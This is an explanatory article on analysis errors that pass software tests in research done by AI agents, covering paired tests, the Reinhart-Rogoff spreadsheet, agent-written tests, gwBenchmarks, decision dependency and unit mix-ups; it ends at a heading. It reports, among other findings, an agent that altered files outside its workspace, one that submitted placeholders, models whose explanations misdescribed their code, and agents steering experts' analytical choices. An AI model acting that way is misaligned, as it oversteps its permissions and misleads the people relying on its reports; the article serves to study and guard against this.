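# Wrong analyses in correct code, and how to find them in AI-produced research

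## What a passing test shows, and what it leaves open

A methodological error is a fault in the design of an analysis, such as a statistical test that does not suit the data or a model that leaves out something important. An implementation error is a fault in the program that makes it compute something other than what the design specifies. Programmers test for implementation errors by running the code on inputs with known correct outputs and comparing the results. A methodological error can survive every such test, because the code can carry out a flawed design correctly.

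Researchers have always made both sorts of error. But AI agents, programs built on language models that work through many steps on their own, now choose analyses, code them, write tests for the code and report the results. The person judging the work may see little more than an answer and a list of passed tests. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports an audit of 580 runs on three benchmarks in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, had scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong result with no sign of failure. This is a share of failed runs, not an overall error rate, and it includes errors in both code and method.

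### From question to output

Several steps lie between a research question and a printed result. For example, a researcher might ask whether a course raises people's exam scores. The estimand is the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate, defined independently of any method of estimating it. In this example, it is the average change in score from before the course to after it, among people like those who took it. The specification is the statement, written or implied, of what the code is supposed to compute, such as "a two-sample t-test on the before and after scores". The code carries out the specification and produces the output.

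A test of the code checks only whether the code matches its specification. It can therefore detect an implementation error but not a methodological one, in which the code matches the specification but the specified analysis does not answer the research question.

Suppose five people score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 before the course and, in the same order, 62, 71, 83, 92 and 102 after it. An agent writes a function for the two-sample t-test, which divides the difference between two group means by the standard error of that difference. It checks the function's results against a reference library, and they agree to ten decimal places. The mean has risen from 80 to 82, but scores vary widely within each group (the variances are 250 and 255.5), so the standard error is about 10 and t is about 0.2. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if nothing had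 really changed, is about 0.85. The agent reports no detectable effect.

But these are the same people, so the test should use how much each person changed: 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 points. The mean change is again 2, but the variance of the changes is only 0.5, which makes the standard error √(0.5/5), or about 0.32. Now t is about 6.3 and p is about 0.003. The 95% confidence interval for the mean change is 1.1 to 2.9 points, instead of roughly −21 to 25.

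The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so here it is 250 + 255.5 − 2 × 252.5 = 0.5. The unpaired test assumes the covariance is zero, so it counts the large, stable differences between people as noise in the change.

Every unit test (a test of one small piece of code) passes either way. The agent could also test that identical groups give a t of zero and that swapping the groups flips its sign, but these tests would pass too. The function receives only two lists of numbers. The choice between the paired and unpaired tests depends on whether entries in the same position come from the same person, and the lists don't contain that information. If the ten scores had come from ten different people, the same code would have been correct, because the unpaired test would have been the right one.

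The paired test's p-value of 0.003 is good evidence that the five people's scores rose, but poor evidence that the course caused the rise. With no comparison group, they may have improved simply because they sat the exam twice. That gap is further up the chain, between the question and the estimand.

### Verification, validation and the test oracle

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the software meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification captures what the customer needs. Easterbrook, who drafted these definitions for NASA in the 1990s, describes verification as relatively objective and validation as extremely subjective in *the difference between verification and validation* (2010). Unit tests are a form of verification, while deciding that before-and-after scores call for a paired test is part of validation.

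He also cautions that climate models have no detailed specification, because their builders refine them step by step, so definitions that rely on a specification don't make much sense for them. Exploratory data analyses often develop in the same way. A reviewer then has to infer the specification from the code before asking whether it was a good one.

In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) described the distinction for numerical simulation as "solving the equations right" versus "solving the right equations". He concluded that nobody can validate a code, only a calculation, or a range of calculations, made with it. A program that treats air as incompressible may solve its equations perfectly and still be useless for a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20. Similarly, someone has to justify each new use of the t-test function, however well it has performed before.

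Every test also needs a test oracle, a way to determine whether the output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys where oracles come from. Some rest on a formal specification, others on something like an earlier version of the program, and some only on the expectation that a program should not crash. The survey defines the "ground truth" as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and calls a real oracle sound if the ground truth would accept everything the real oracle accepts. By that definition, the reference library is a sound oracle for the t-test formula but not for the research question, because it accepts a t of 0.2 that the ground truth for that question would reject.

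Barr and colleagues point out that the ground truth is out of reach in all but trivial cases. When no automatic oracle will do, the last resort is a person with informal knowledge of the field. Data analysts have one partial substitute, which is to simulate data with a known answer and run the whole analysis on them.

### The debt study

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which became one of the most influential papers in the debate over government austerity. They sorted annual data for 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP), and averaged economic growth in each group. Average growth was about 3% to 4% a year in the three lower-debt groups and −0.1% in the fourth, where debt was above 90% of GDP.

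Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce these figures from the public data. They then obtained the working spreadsheet and found several problems in it. A formula mistakenly averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also left out the early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which Reinhart and Rogoff's paper did not explain. The third problem was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's years above 90% and then averaged the countries, so New Zealand's single remaining year, 1951, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as Britain's 19 years, with average growth of 2.4%.

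With all the data, and with every country-year counting equally, mean growth above 90% comes to 2.2%. Herndon and colleagues then put the problems back, alone and together:

| Departure from the full recalculation | Mean growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Country weighting only | 1.9% |
| Slip and missing years | 1.7% |
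| Slip and country weighting | 1.4% |
| Missing years and country weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a small copying error | −0.1% |

The published figure is 2.3 percentage points below the recalculated one. The slip accounts for 0.3 points (13%) of the difference, whether one adds it first or last. The missing years and the weighting together account for 1.9 points (83%). The copying error, which changed New Zealand's −7.6% to −7.9%, accounts for the remaining 0.1 points.

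Dividing the 1.9 points is harder, because each choice makes the other's effect larger. Either one alone lowers the result by 0.3 points. Together they leave New Zealand with one terrible year and give that year an eighth of the total weight. If we average each factor's effect over every order in which the three could be introduced, the missing years account for roughly 0.9 points (38% of the discrepancy) and the weighting for 1.0 (44%), while the slip still accounts for about 0.3.

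An ordinary test, checking that the number of countries going into the average equals the number in the data, would have caught the slip. No test could have caught the weighting, because the spreadsheet worked as intended. In their 2013 reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics*, Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the slip at once, rejected the charge of selective exclusion, and defended the weighting, quoting the econometrician James Hamilton's view that the alternative had no obvious advantage. They also pointed out that they had stressed medians, which are less sensitive to a year like New Zealand's 1951.

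There is some case for weighting countries equally, and Herndon and colleagues make part of it. Growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so Britain's 19 years do not carry 19 times the information of New Zealand's one. That justifies giving Britain less than 19 times New Zealand's weight, but hardly justifies giving them the same weight. The more basic disagreement is over what to estimate. The original paper estimated growth in the average country that has carried high debt, without explaining that choice, while Herndon and colleagues estimated growth in the average year of high debt.

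The missing years show that whether an error counts as a coding mistake can depend on what someone wrote down. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, treat the omission of New Zealand's 1948 and 1949 as a coding mistake because their spreadsheet's summary table listed those years as included. By that account, testing the spreadsheet against the table would have found the omission. Their corrected mean for the top group, still with equal weight for each country, is 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical series they use for New Zealand. Again, testing the code cannot show which series to use.

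### When one system writes the plan, the code and the tests

Herndon and colleagues checked the spreadsheet as outsiders, with their own idea of what the average should mean. When an AI agent plans, codes and tests an analysis itself, there is no such outsider. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the problem using S for what the user needs and Ŝ for the agent's reading of it. The agent derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ, so if Ŝ differs from S, the program can pass every test while both are wrong. In the exam example, Ŝ is "compare two groups", so every test the agent thinks of will test a comparison of two groups.

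Giving the testing to a second agent helps only if that agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation from its code, notes or tests. Even then, both agents may run on the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 4% of errors will get past both. If they have the same blind spots, that rate rises towards 20%. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they are much closer to the second case, though how close has to be measured.

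Experiments on ordinary software support this. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), language models that wrote tests after faulty code tended to copy the fault into the tests. These tests had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests generated independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown buggy code wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behavior and fewer that exposed it. Some pipelines make this worse through the common practice of discarding any generated test that fails on the current code. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) notes that this can remove exactly the tests that would have revealed a defect.

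Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests does not fully solve the problem either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from the specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct implementation written by a human. The correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites. The rest presumably contained assumptions that the models had added themselves. The model whose suites most often accepted the correct code was also the worst at rejecting wrong code. Its suites rejected only 13% of the wrong implementations, although that figure is based on just seven repositories.

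All of these experiments concern software bugs, where the right behaviour is at least settled. Even there, agents' own tests are a weak guide. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *FEATUREARC* that only 52.7% of the development stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed hidden tests of the new behaviour. A methodological error is probably harder to catch by testing. The user who asks for "the effect of the course" may never have considered pairing, so perhaps nobody has an S in mind that the tests could miss.

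Training does not obviously help. Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and each update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they fail. Correctly coded paired and unpaired analyses both earn 1 if each one's tests check its own formula. A typical update depends on how far an attempt's reward is above or below the average, so equal rewards won't change which of the two analyses the model tends to use.

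The reward may even favour crude analyses, because an analysis that handles repeated measurements or missing data properly has more parts, and so more places where a test can fail. The exception is when an expert has worked out the right analysis in advance and the tests compare the agent's final answer with the expert's. The reward then favours the right method, because the tests rely on validation the expert has already done.

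### Higher coverage and deliberately broken code

People who doubt a test suite usually ask for a more thorough one. The most common measure of thoroughness is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. A coverage report will show, for example, if a branch that handles missing scores has never run. It doesn't show whether the tests check the results correctly. The survey of generated tests describes a program called CRC_GEN whose tests executed every statement, though none of their assertions (the lines that state the expected result) was correct. Similarly, a t-test function takes only a few lines, so a single test covers all of it, whether the function implements the paired or the unpaired version.

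Mutation testing is more demanding than measuring coverage because it checks whether the test suite would detect a fault. The tester breaks the code, for example by changing a "less than" sign to a "greater than" sign, and checks that at least one test now fails. If none does, the suite was probably not checking that line properly. Some changes make no difference to the output, however, and these "equivalent mutants" make the score harder to interpret. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) recommends the method under the name "falsification tests", above all where a single agent writes the code and the tests and then judges the tests itself.

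The exam example shows the limit of this kind of testing. If the tester changes the divisor in the variance formula from n − 1 to n, the unpaired t moves from 0.20 to 0.22 and the comparison with the reference library fails, as it should. If the tester instead replaces the unpaired calculation with the paired one, the value jumps to 6.3 and the comparison fails again, but this time the suite has rejected the correct analysis. When the specification is wrong, the correct method counts as another mutant, and a stronger suite will reject it more reliably. Barnes is careful to leave the accuracy of the results outside the scope of his recommendations.

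### Execution and method in gwBenchmarks

*gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) separated bad code from bad method on real scientific problems. It gave AI agents eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, the study of ripples in spacetime from events such as black hole mergers. A typical task was to build a fast approximation to a computationally intensive simulation. The agents wrote their own code and scored their own work as they went. A separate process, whose files the agents could read but not change, then scored each submission on the complete validation data with a fixed measure of error.

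Two of the fifteen agent configurations failed basic checks on the submission, one because it had altered files outside its workspace and the other because it had handed in placeholders. Among the other thirteen, Islam and colleagues distinguish failures of execution, where a coding error may leave the agent with nothing to submit, from failures of scientific method, where the code runs and the output looks plausible but the method, the physical assumptions or the evaluation is wrong. For instance, when agents had to derive and program a new correction to the signal, some of the larger errors came from an incorrect formula for the wave's phase.

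Several agents measured success incorrectly. Three of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, used variants of the mean absolute error in tasks that called for the root-mean-square error. Errors of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same mean absolute error as errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, but the root-mean-square error is 2.0 for the first set and 2.8 for the second, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Large misses mattered on one of these tasks, predicting the recoil of a merged black hole, where the 95th-percentile error was about seven times the median. Other agents compared waveforms without the prescribed weighting for detector noise, and two checked their waveform models on only 20 and 64 validation samples.

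Whether a substituted metric counts as a methodological error depends on whose specification the code is checked against, as with New Zealand's missing years. The code departed from the task's instructions, but it may well have followed the agent's own plan exactly, in which case tests written from that plan would have passed.

Islam and colleagues also ran two sets of fixed scripts over the agents' saved files to look for possible problems. One set produced 34 findings about evaluation and the other 78, but they searched for different problems, so neither count measures how often agents fail. Another script searched each agent's log of changes for 21 phrases that would indicate a negative result. It found none for nine of the thirteen agents, even though some of the logs were thousands of words long.

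The benchmark could expose a wrong metric because its designers had chosen the right one beforehand, in a field with precise simulations to compare against. Islam and colleagues expect that fields whose results are harder to check directly will need other ways to check them.

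## Writing down the question and the target quantity first

Unlike gwBenchmarks, most research projects have no designer who settled the right measure in advance. A reviewer who begins by reading the agent's code can therefore easily accept whatever quantity it computes. Before anyone opens the code, the person responsible for the analysis writes down the population, the outcome, the comparison, the summary measure (such as a mean or a median) and the intended use of the result. They then read the code and check whether it estimates the quantity they described.

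For the exam study, the statement might begin with "among adults who take the course, the mean change in each person's score from the week before it to the week after". The reviewer can tell from the words "each person's" that the code must match each person's two scores, whichever statistical test it uses. If the statement also gives the intended use, the reviewer can see why the missing comparison group matters. A college deciding whether to keep funding the course needs to know what the same people would have scored without it.

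### When a successful treatment hides the risk

The intended use matters most when past decisions have changed the outcomes in the data. For example, the staff of a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate, and the families they investigate also receive services such as counseling and home visits. The agency wants a model to predict, from what staff know at the time of a call, which children will be reported again within six months, so that staff can investigate those cases.

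Suppose the agency has records of 1,000 calls about families with many warning signs and 1,000 about families with few. The staff are good at their jobs, so they investigated most of the calls with many warning signs, and the services worked:

| | Many warning signs | Few warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of another report without investigation | 40% | 20% |
| Risk with investigation | 10% | 10% |
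| Calls investigated | 900 | 100 |
| New reports after investigation | 90 | 10 |
| New reports without investigation | 40 | 180 |
| Recorded rate of new reports | 13% | 19% |

A model trained on all these records will predict 13% for the families with many warning signs and 19% for the others, which is the wrong way round. If the agency followed the model and investigated only the families with few warning signs, a similar set of 2,000 calls would lead to 500 new reports. Investigating only the families with many warning signs would lead to 300, compared with 320 under the old practice.

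The usual test of a predictive model, comparing its predictions with records held out of training, would not reveal the mistake, because those records would also show rates of about 13% and 19%. A correct model, predicting 40% and 20%, would appear to overestimate the risk badly.

In statistical notation, X is what staff know about the family at the time of the call, Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the same child would have had without an investigation. The model trained on all records estimates E[Y | X], the expected recorded outcome for families with features X. The agency needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome if staff do not investigate. For the families with many warning signs, E[Y | X] is the average of the two risks, weighted by how often staff made each decision in the past: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%.

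The simplest remedy is to train only on the calls that staff did not investigate. Writing T = 0 for those calls, the justification has two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The second equality holds because the recorded outcome of an uninvestigated call is, by definition, its outcome without investigation. The first is an assumption called conditional ignorability, which means that among families with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate was unrelated to how the child would have fared without an investigation. The method also requires overlap, meaning that staff left some calls of every kind uninvestigated.

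In the example, training on uninvestigated calls gives the correct risks, 40/100 = 40% and 180/900 = 20%. But suppose staff could hear from callers' voices which families were safer, and left uninvestigated only the 100 safest families with many warning signs, whose true risk was 15%. The same code would then predict 15% for all families with many warning signs, although their average risk is still 40%. Nobody could detect this from the code or the recorded data, so the person responsible has to write down the assumption that uninvestigated families are representative of their group, and ask the hotline's staff whether it is plausible.

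### Whether language models notice the problem

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on this problem, which they call decision dependency. They used three settings. The first was a child-welfare hotline, using synthetic records with roughly the same averages as the example above. The second was a program of extra care for patients, where the target was expected healthcare cost without enrollment. The third was a job-training program, where the target was expected earnings without training.

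Each request described the task, explained the variables, gave ten sample rows and asked for Python code. Zhang and Coston varied only the guidance at the end, using seven versions that ranged from no guidance to a complete specification. They sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset. They accepted code that trained only on untreated cases, included the treatment as a predictor and set it to zero when predicting, or reweighted the untreated cases to represent everyone. They had another language model score the code without running it. In a check on the newer models' responses, its scores matched one researcher's in 104 of 105 cases.

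The table shows the percentage of responses whose code estimated the right target. The older group has six models, tested in August 2026. The newer group has five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tested in September.

| Guidance in the prompt | Older: child welfare | Older: healthcare | Older: employment | Newer: child welfare | Newer: healthcare | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
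| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Practical setting | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Setting, target in brief | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Setting, target in detail | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Formal target and assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure only | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

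Even the prompt without guidance stated that investigated families received services and that the predictions would inform future screening decisions. The task was to model the recorded outcome, so predicting E[Y | X] met the literal request. Only the intended use of the predictions showed that the request was for the wrong quantity.

The newer models' 23% in child welfare is an average across models that varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the right target in 24 of 30 responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, and the other three models in 3 of 90 combined. The employment data come from a job-training study that is well known in causal inference research, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better there because their training data included that research. If so, the 78% is a poor guide to how they would do on unfamiliar data. The healthcare failures would matter less on average,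 because fewer than 1% of the patients were enrolled in the program. But those patients were presumably among the sickest, and the program most needs accurate predictions for them.

The near-perfect results from describing the practical setting don't show that a little context is enough, because only someone who had already noticed the problem could have written that description. It included the possibility that investigation might protect children, and it allowed the model to use the screening decision in training but not as an input afterwards.

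Many responses mentioned the problem in prose but left it in the code. Among the newer models without guidance, 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses did this. The scoring model found that most of these responses explicitly warned that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention (63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, 25 of the 60 healthcare cases and all 21 employment cases). A user would have had a good chance of catching the error by reading the whole explanation, but not by only running the code.

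The explanation can also be falsely reassuring. With the three prompts that described the setting, 8.1% of the older models' responses claimed to estimate the intended target when the code did not, or described the code inaccurately, compared with 3.8% without guidance. These models seem to have sometimes repeated the prompt's partial description of the target without implementing it. The newer models made such claims in only 2 of 1,350 responses to the same three prompts.

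When the prompt told models only to train on untreated cases, they wrote the right code but rarely gave the reasons for it. Among correct responses, only 2.4% of the older models' and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption behind the method.

Zhang and Coston recommend checking which columns the code uses, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it makes predictions. They have not tested this advice in practice, but it fits well with the written statement. For the hotline, the comparison might look like this:

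| Item | Written statement | What to look for in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every child reported to the hotline | Which rows the code drops |
| Outcome | Another report within six months | Which column it predicts, and over what period |
| Comparison | What would happen without an investigation | Whether investigated calls enter the training data, and with what weights |
| Summary measure | Average risk among children with the same recorded features | Whether the output is a probability or just a label |
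| Intended use | Choosing which new calls to investigate | Whether the model needs information that only becomes available after the decision |

The weights need close checking because one common method, which reweights both investigated and uninvestigated calls and trains on all of them, resembles the accepted method of reweighting only the uninvestigated ones. In the example, the common method would predict 25% and 15%, halfway between the risks with and without investigation.

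### Whose choices end up in the statement

People who discuss an analysis with an agent before writing their statement may write down the agent's preferences. People usually assume that the agent does the coding while the expert still decides what to measure (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomized trial.

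In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty analysts with experience in causal inference used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, and then recommended whether to roll the program out. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and assess all member farms or only the enrolled ones. They could also weight farms by production or count them equally, and either adjust for differences in the level of yields or compare how yields changed over time in the two groups. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent argued honestly for that option, and participants didn't know about the coin flip.

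These are mostly the choices the written statement should settle, and they can easily reverse a recommendation. Suppose a farm producing 900 tonnes raises its yield by 1%, while one producing 100 tonnes raises its yield by 10%. The average increase per farm is 5.5%, but total production rises by only 1.9%. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial, the participants had a threshold of 3% to 4% for judging the program. With these two farms, the choice of weighting alone would determine whether the program met that threshold.

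Participants chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time, against the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Switching the agent's preference to an option raised the probability that participants chose it from 14% to 86%, or about 72 percentage points. According to Obozrevatel, participants followed the agent's preference 92% of the time for the outcome measure, 90% for weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for the choice of farms.

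Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected participants from the AI agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, says that participants who had already expressed a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Mediafax reports that 54% of participants recommended a rollout when the agent favored it and 36% when it did not, but the effect was not statistically significant in the trial's main analysis (p = 0.069). The earlier choices, however, had already shaped the numbers by then. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the program from the agents' assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions. Always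 guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Asking the analysts afterwards would have revealed little of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were always defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in itself, and an analyst with no firm view might reasonably accept a good argument. The trial also involved only one task, and the researchers gave the agents strong preferences. Working with an agent may have improved the analyses. According to Mediafax, 3 of the 50 participants made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of 11 other analysts who chose to work without an agent. But the 11 were less experienced on average, so the difference may have little to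 do with the agent.

The trial is good evidence that an expert can be involved in an analysis without choosing the estimand, which is a strong reason to write the statement before talking to the agent. The trial did not test writing it first, so it is unclear whether experts would stick to a written statement more than to an opinion, but a written statement would at least make any change visible. Turner suggests standing instructions that make the agent point out each such choice and explain why the analyst might decide differently. This is sensible and takes little effort, though he doesn't report any test of it.

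### How much detail the plan needs

A clear estimand can still leave a lot for the agent to guess. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) studied how much published methods descriptions leave out. It used 48 social-science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted each paper's methods but not its results. Agents then had to rewrite the analysis from that description and the original data, with no access to the paper or its code.

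The best combination of model and agent software got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. For the tables that came out worse, another AI agent compared the new code with the original to trace the causes of the discrepancies. The largest share came from papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly, followed by errors by the agents.

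The missing details were often small. One paper did not explain how its data coded party membership. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrat, and another correctly assumed that 200 did. Another paper did not specify which type of F-statistic it reported, and an agent that used its software's default computed the wrong type.

An AI system assigned the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain. The number of discrepancies attributed to the papers also varied between agents, because a lucky or well-informed guess produces no discrepancy. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times each on 20 of the papers. The overall grades of the tables were mostly stable, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between pairs of runs by the same agent.

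Besides the estimand, the plan should specify the column for each variable, the meaning of its codes, which records to exclude, and how to handle missing values. One way to find gaps, borrowed from Kohler and colleagues' design, is to give the plan and the data to a second agent that has not seen the first agent's code, then compare the results. A disagreement suggests that the plan left something open or that one agent made a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both agents may fill a gap with the same wrong default.

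Clearer instructions may also make an agent less sensitive to how someone frames the task. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this with GLM-5.2 on a medical dataset in which the treatment was harmful. One version of the task named the total causal effect as the estimand. Another also stated that follow-up visits and medication use came after the treatment. Adjusting for such variables can hide part of the harm, because the treatment may cause harm partly through them. The paper tentatively concludes that framing may have less effect when the user knows the right analysis and makes that clear.

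### Fixing the plan before the agent sees the data

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before seeing the data, so that the results can't influence the choice of analysis. It matters more with AI agents because they can try many analyses quickly. If there is no real effect and an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the true figure is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

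Preregistration is in one respect easier to enforce for an agent than for a person, because a researcher can't forget a dataset they have already worked with, while the file can be withheld from an agent until the plan has a timestamp. This works less well for public datasets, which the underlying model may have seen in training. Zhang and Coston renamed the variables and slightly altered the numbers in their published datasets to make them harder to recognize, but some responses still named the source. Someone could also run the agent ten times and keep only the most convenient result, so the registration should commit them to reporting every run.

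Nobody writing a fixed plan can anticipate everything in the data. An agent may find that a third of the scores are missing, or that a column changed its meaning halfway through the study. Following the plan anyway could produce a worse analysis than an unplanned one. A strict plan also leaves no room for noticing something unexpected, which is often the reason for collecting data.

A fixed plan can still leave some room to respond to the data. The agent can see the data dictionary and all the predictors while the outcome column stays hidden, which is enough to find many coding problems. The plan can include rules for foreseeable trouble, such as what to do if more than 10% of the scores are missing. With a large dataset, the agent can explore one half freely, and then the person responsible fixes a plan and tests it on the other half. The standard error is then about 41% larger (a factor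 of √2) than it would be with the full data. That increase matters little with 20,000 records, but the exam study has only five people, which is too few to split.

The items in the written statement are the most important ones to hold fixed, because changing any of them usually changes the question. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gives a good example from a study of immigration and support for welfare. In one version of the experiment, every agent had to report the average marginal effect of the number of migrants on a combined score of support for welfare. That instruction fixed the exposure, the outcome and the summary measure but left other modeling choices open, and those choices can still produce a wide spread of estimates. After reporting the planned result, an agent can explore other analyses, as long as the report labels them as exploration.

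Preregistration keeps the results from influencing the analysis, but it can't correct a bad plan. A team could preregister a model trained on all the hotline's records, follow the plan exactly, and still send investigators to the wrong families. If the agent or anyone else finds such a mistake after seeing the data, the person responsible should change the plan, record the date and the reason, and report the results of both plans.

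## Checking units, scales and counting conventions

An analysis plan can name the right column for every variable and still misstate what the numbers in it mean. The number 2.0 alone doesn't show whether it is in kilograms or pounds, or whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. A test can check that the code follows a written convention, but not that the convention is right for the data.

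### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because a program broke a written convention. On the way to Mars, the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which navigators used to estimate the trajectory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The navigators were aiming to pass 226 km above Mars. Using corrected values, they later estimated that the spacecraft had come within 57 km, below the lowest altitude it could survive, 80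 km.

This was an implementation error, and a simple test could have caught it. For a thruster that pushes with 10 newtons for one second, the program should have written 10 to the file, but it would have written 2.25. Neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly, and the investigators found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test (NASA (2009)).

The team also had chances to notice the error during the flight. Within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, the navigators saw signs that the files understated the effect of the firings. They could not measure the error directly because they could observe only motion along the line of sight to Earth, and most of the thrust was perpendicular to it. The spacecraft's software used metric units and sent its calculated velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators learned of these figures only long after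 launch. NASA concluded that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have revealed the problem.

If the specification had asked for pound-seconds while the navigation software expected newton-seconds, the program that wrote the file would have passed the same kind of test, and the spacecraft would still have been lost.

### Wrong conventions that pass the tests

Suppose an agent is collecting results for a meta-analysis, which pools the findings of earlier studies. One published trial reports mean scores of 52 and 50 in two groups of 25 people, with "± 2" after each mean. The agent records the 2 as a standard deviation, which describes how much people differ from one another, but it is a standard error, which describes how precisely the trial estimated the mean. According to Cochrane's guide *Analysing continuous data*, the standard deviation is the standard error times the square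 root of the group size, so here it is 2 × √25 = 10.

The agent then calculates d, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. The correct value is 2/10 = 0.2, usually considered a small effect, but the agent gets 2/2 = 1.0, a large one. With the usual formula for the variance of d, the 95% confidence interval is 0.41 to 1.59 instead of −0.36 to 0.76. The inflated result's weight in the meta-analysis falls by only about 11%. The mistake multiplies d by the square root of the group size, so the error is greater in larger studies. With 100 people per group, d would be ten times too large.

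A common mistake in meta-analysis is to use the standard error in place of the standard deviation. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a meta-analysis of strength training in which the average squat rose from 123 to 148 kg. The analysts divided the increase by the standard error of 1.7 kg and reported an effect size of 14.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of 7.7 kg gives 3.1. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* (Sandercock, 2024) cites a review that found statistical errors in 45% of meta-analyses, most commonly this one. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) also lists it among the most common errors.

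A wrong convention can also produce an error that is much harder to notice. The volatility of a share is the standard deviation of its returns. The variances of independent daily returns add, so analysts convert daily volatility to annual volatility by multiplying by the square root of the number of trading days. A daily volatility of 1% becomes 15.9% a year with 252 trading days and 19.1% with 365. If the specification uses 365, code that multiplies by √365 will pass a test against it. That factor is right for a cryptocurrency, which trades every day, but it overstates the volatility of shares by 20%. In a test reported in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), an AI reviewer caught a similar 365-day setting in trading data.

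### How to count the parameters of a language model

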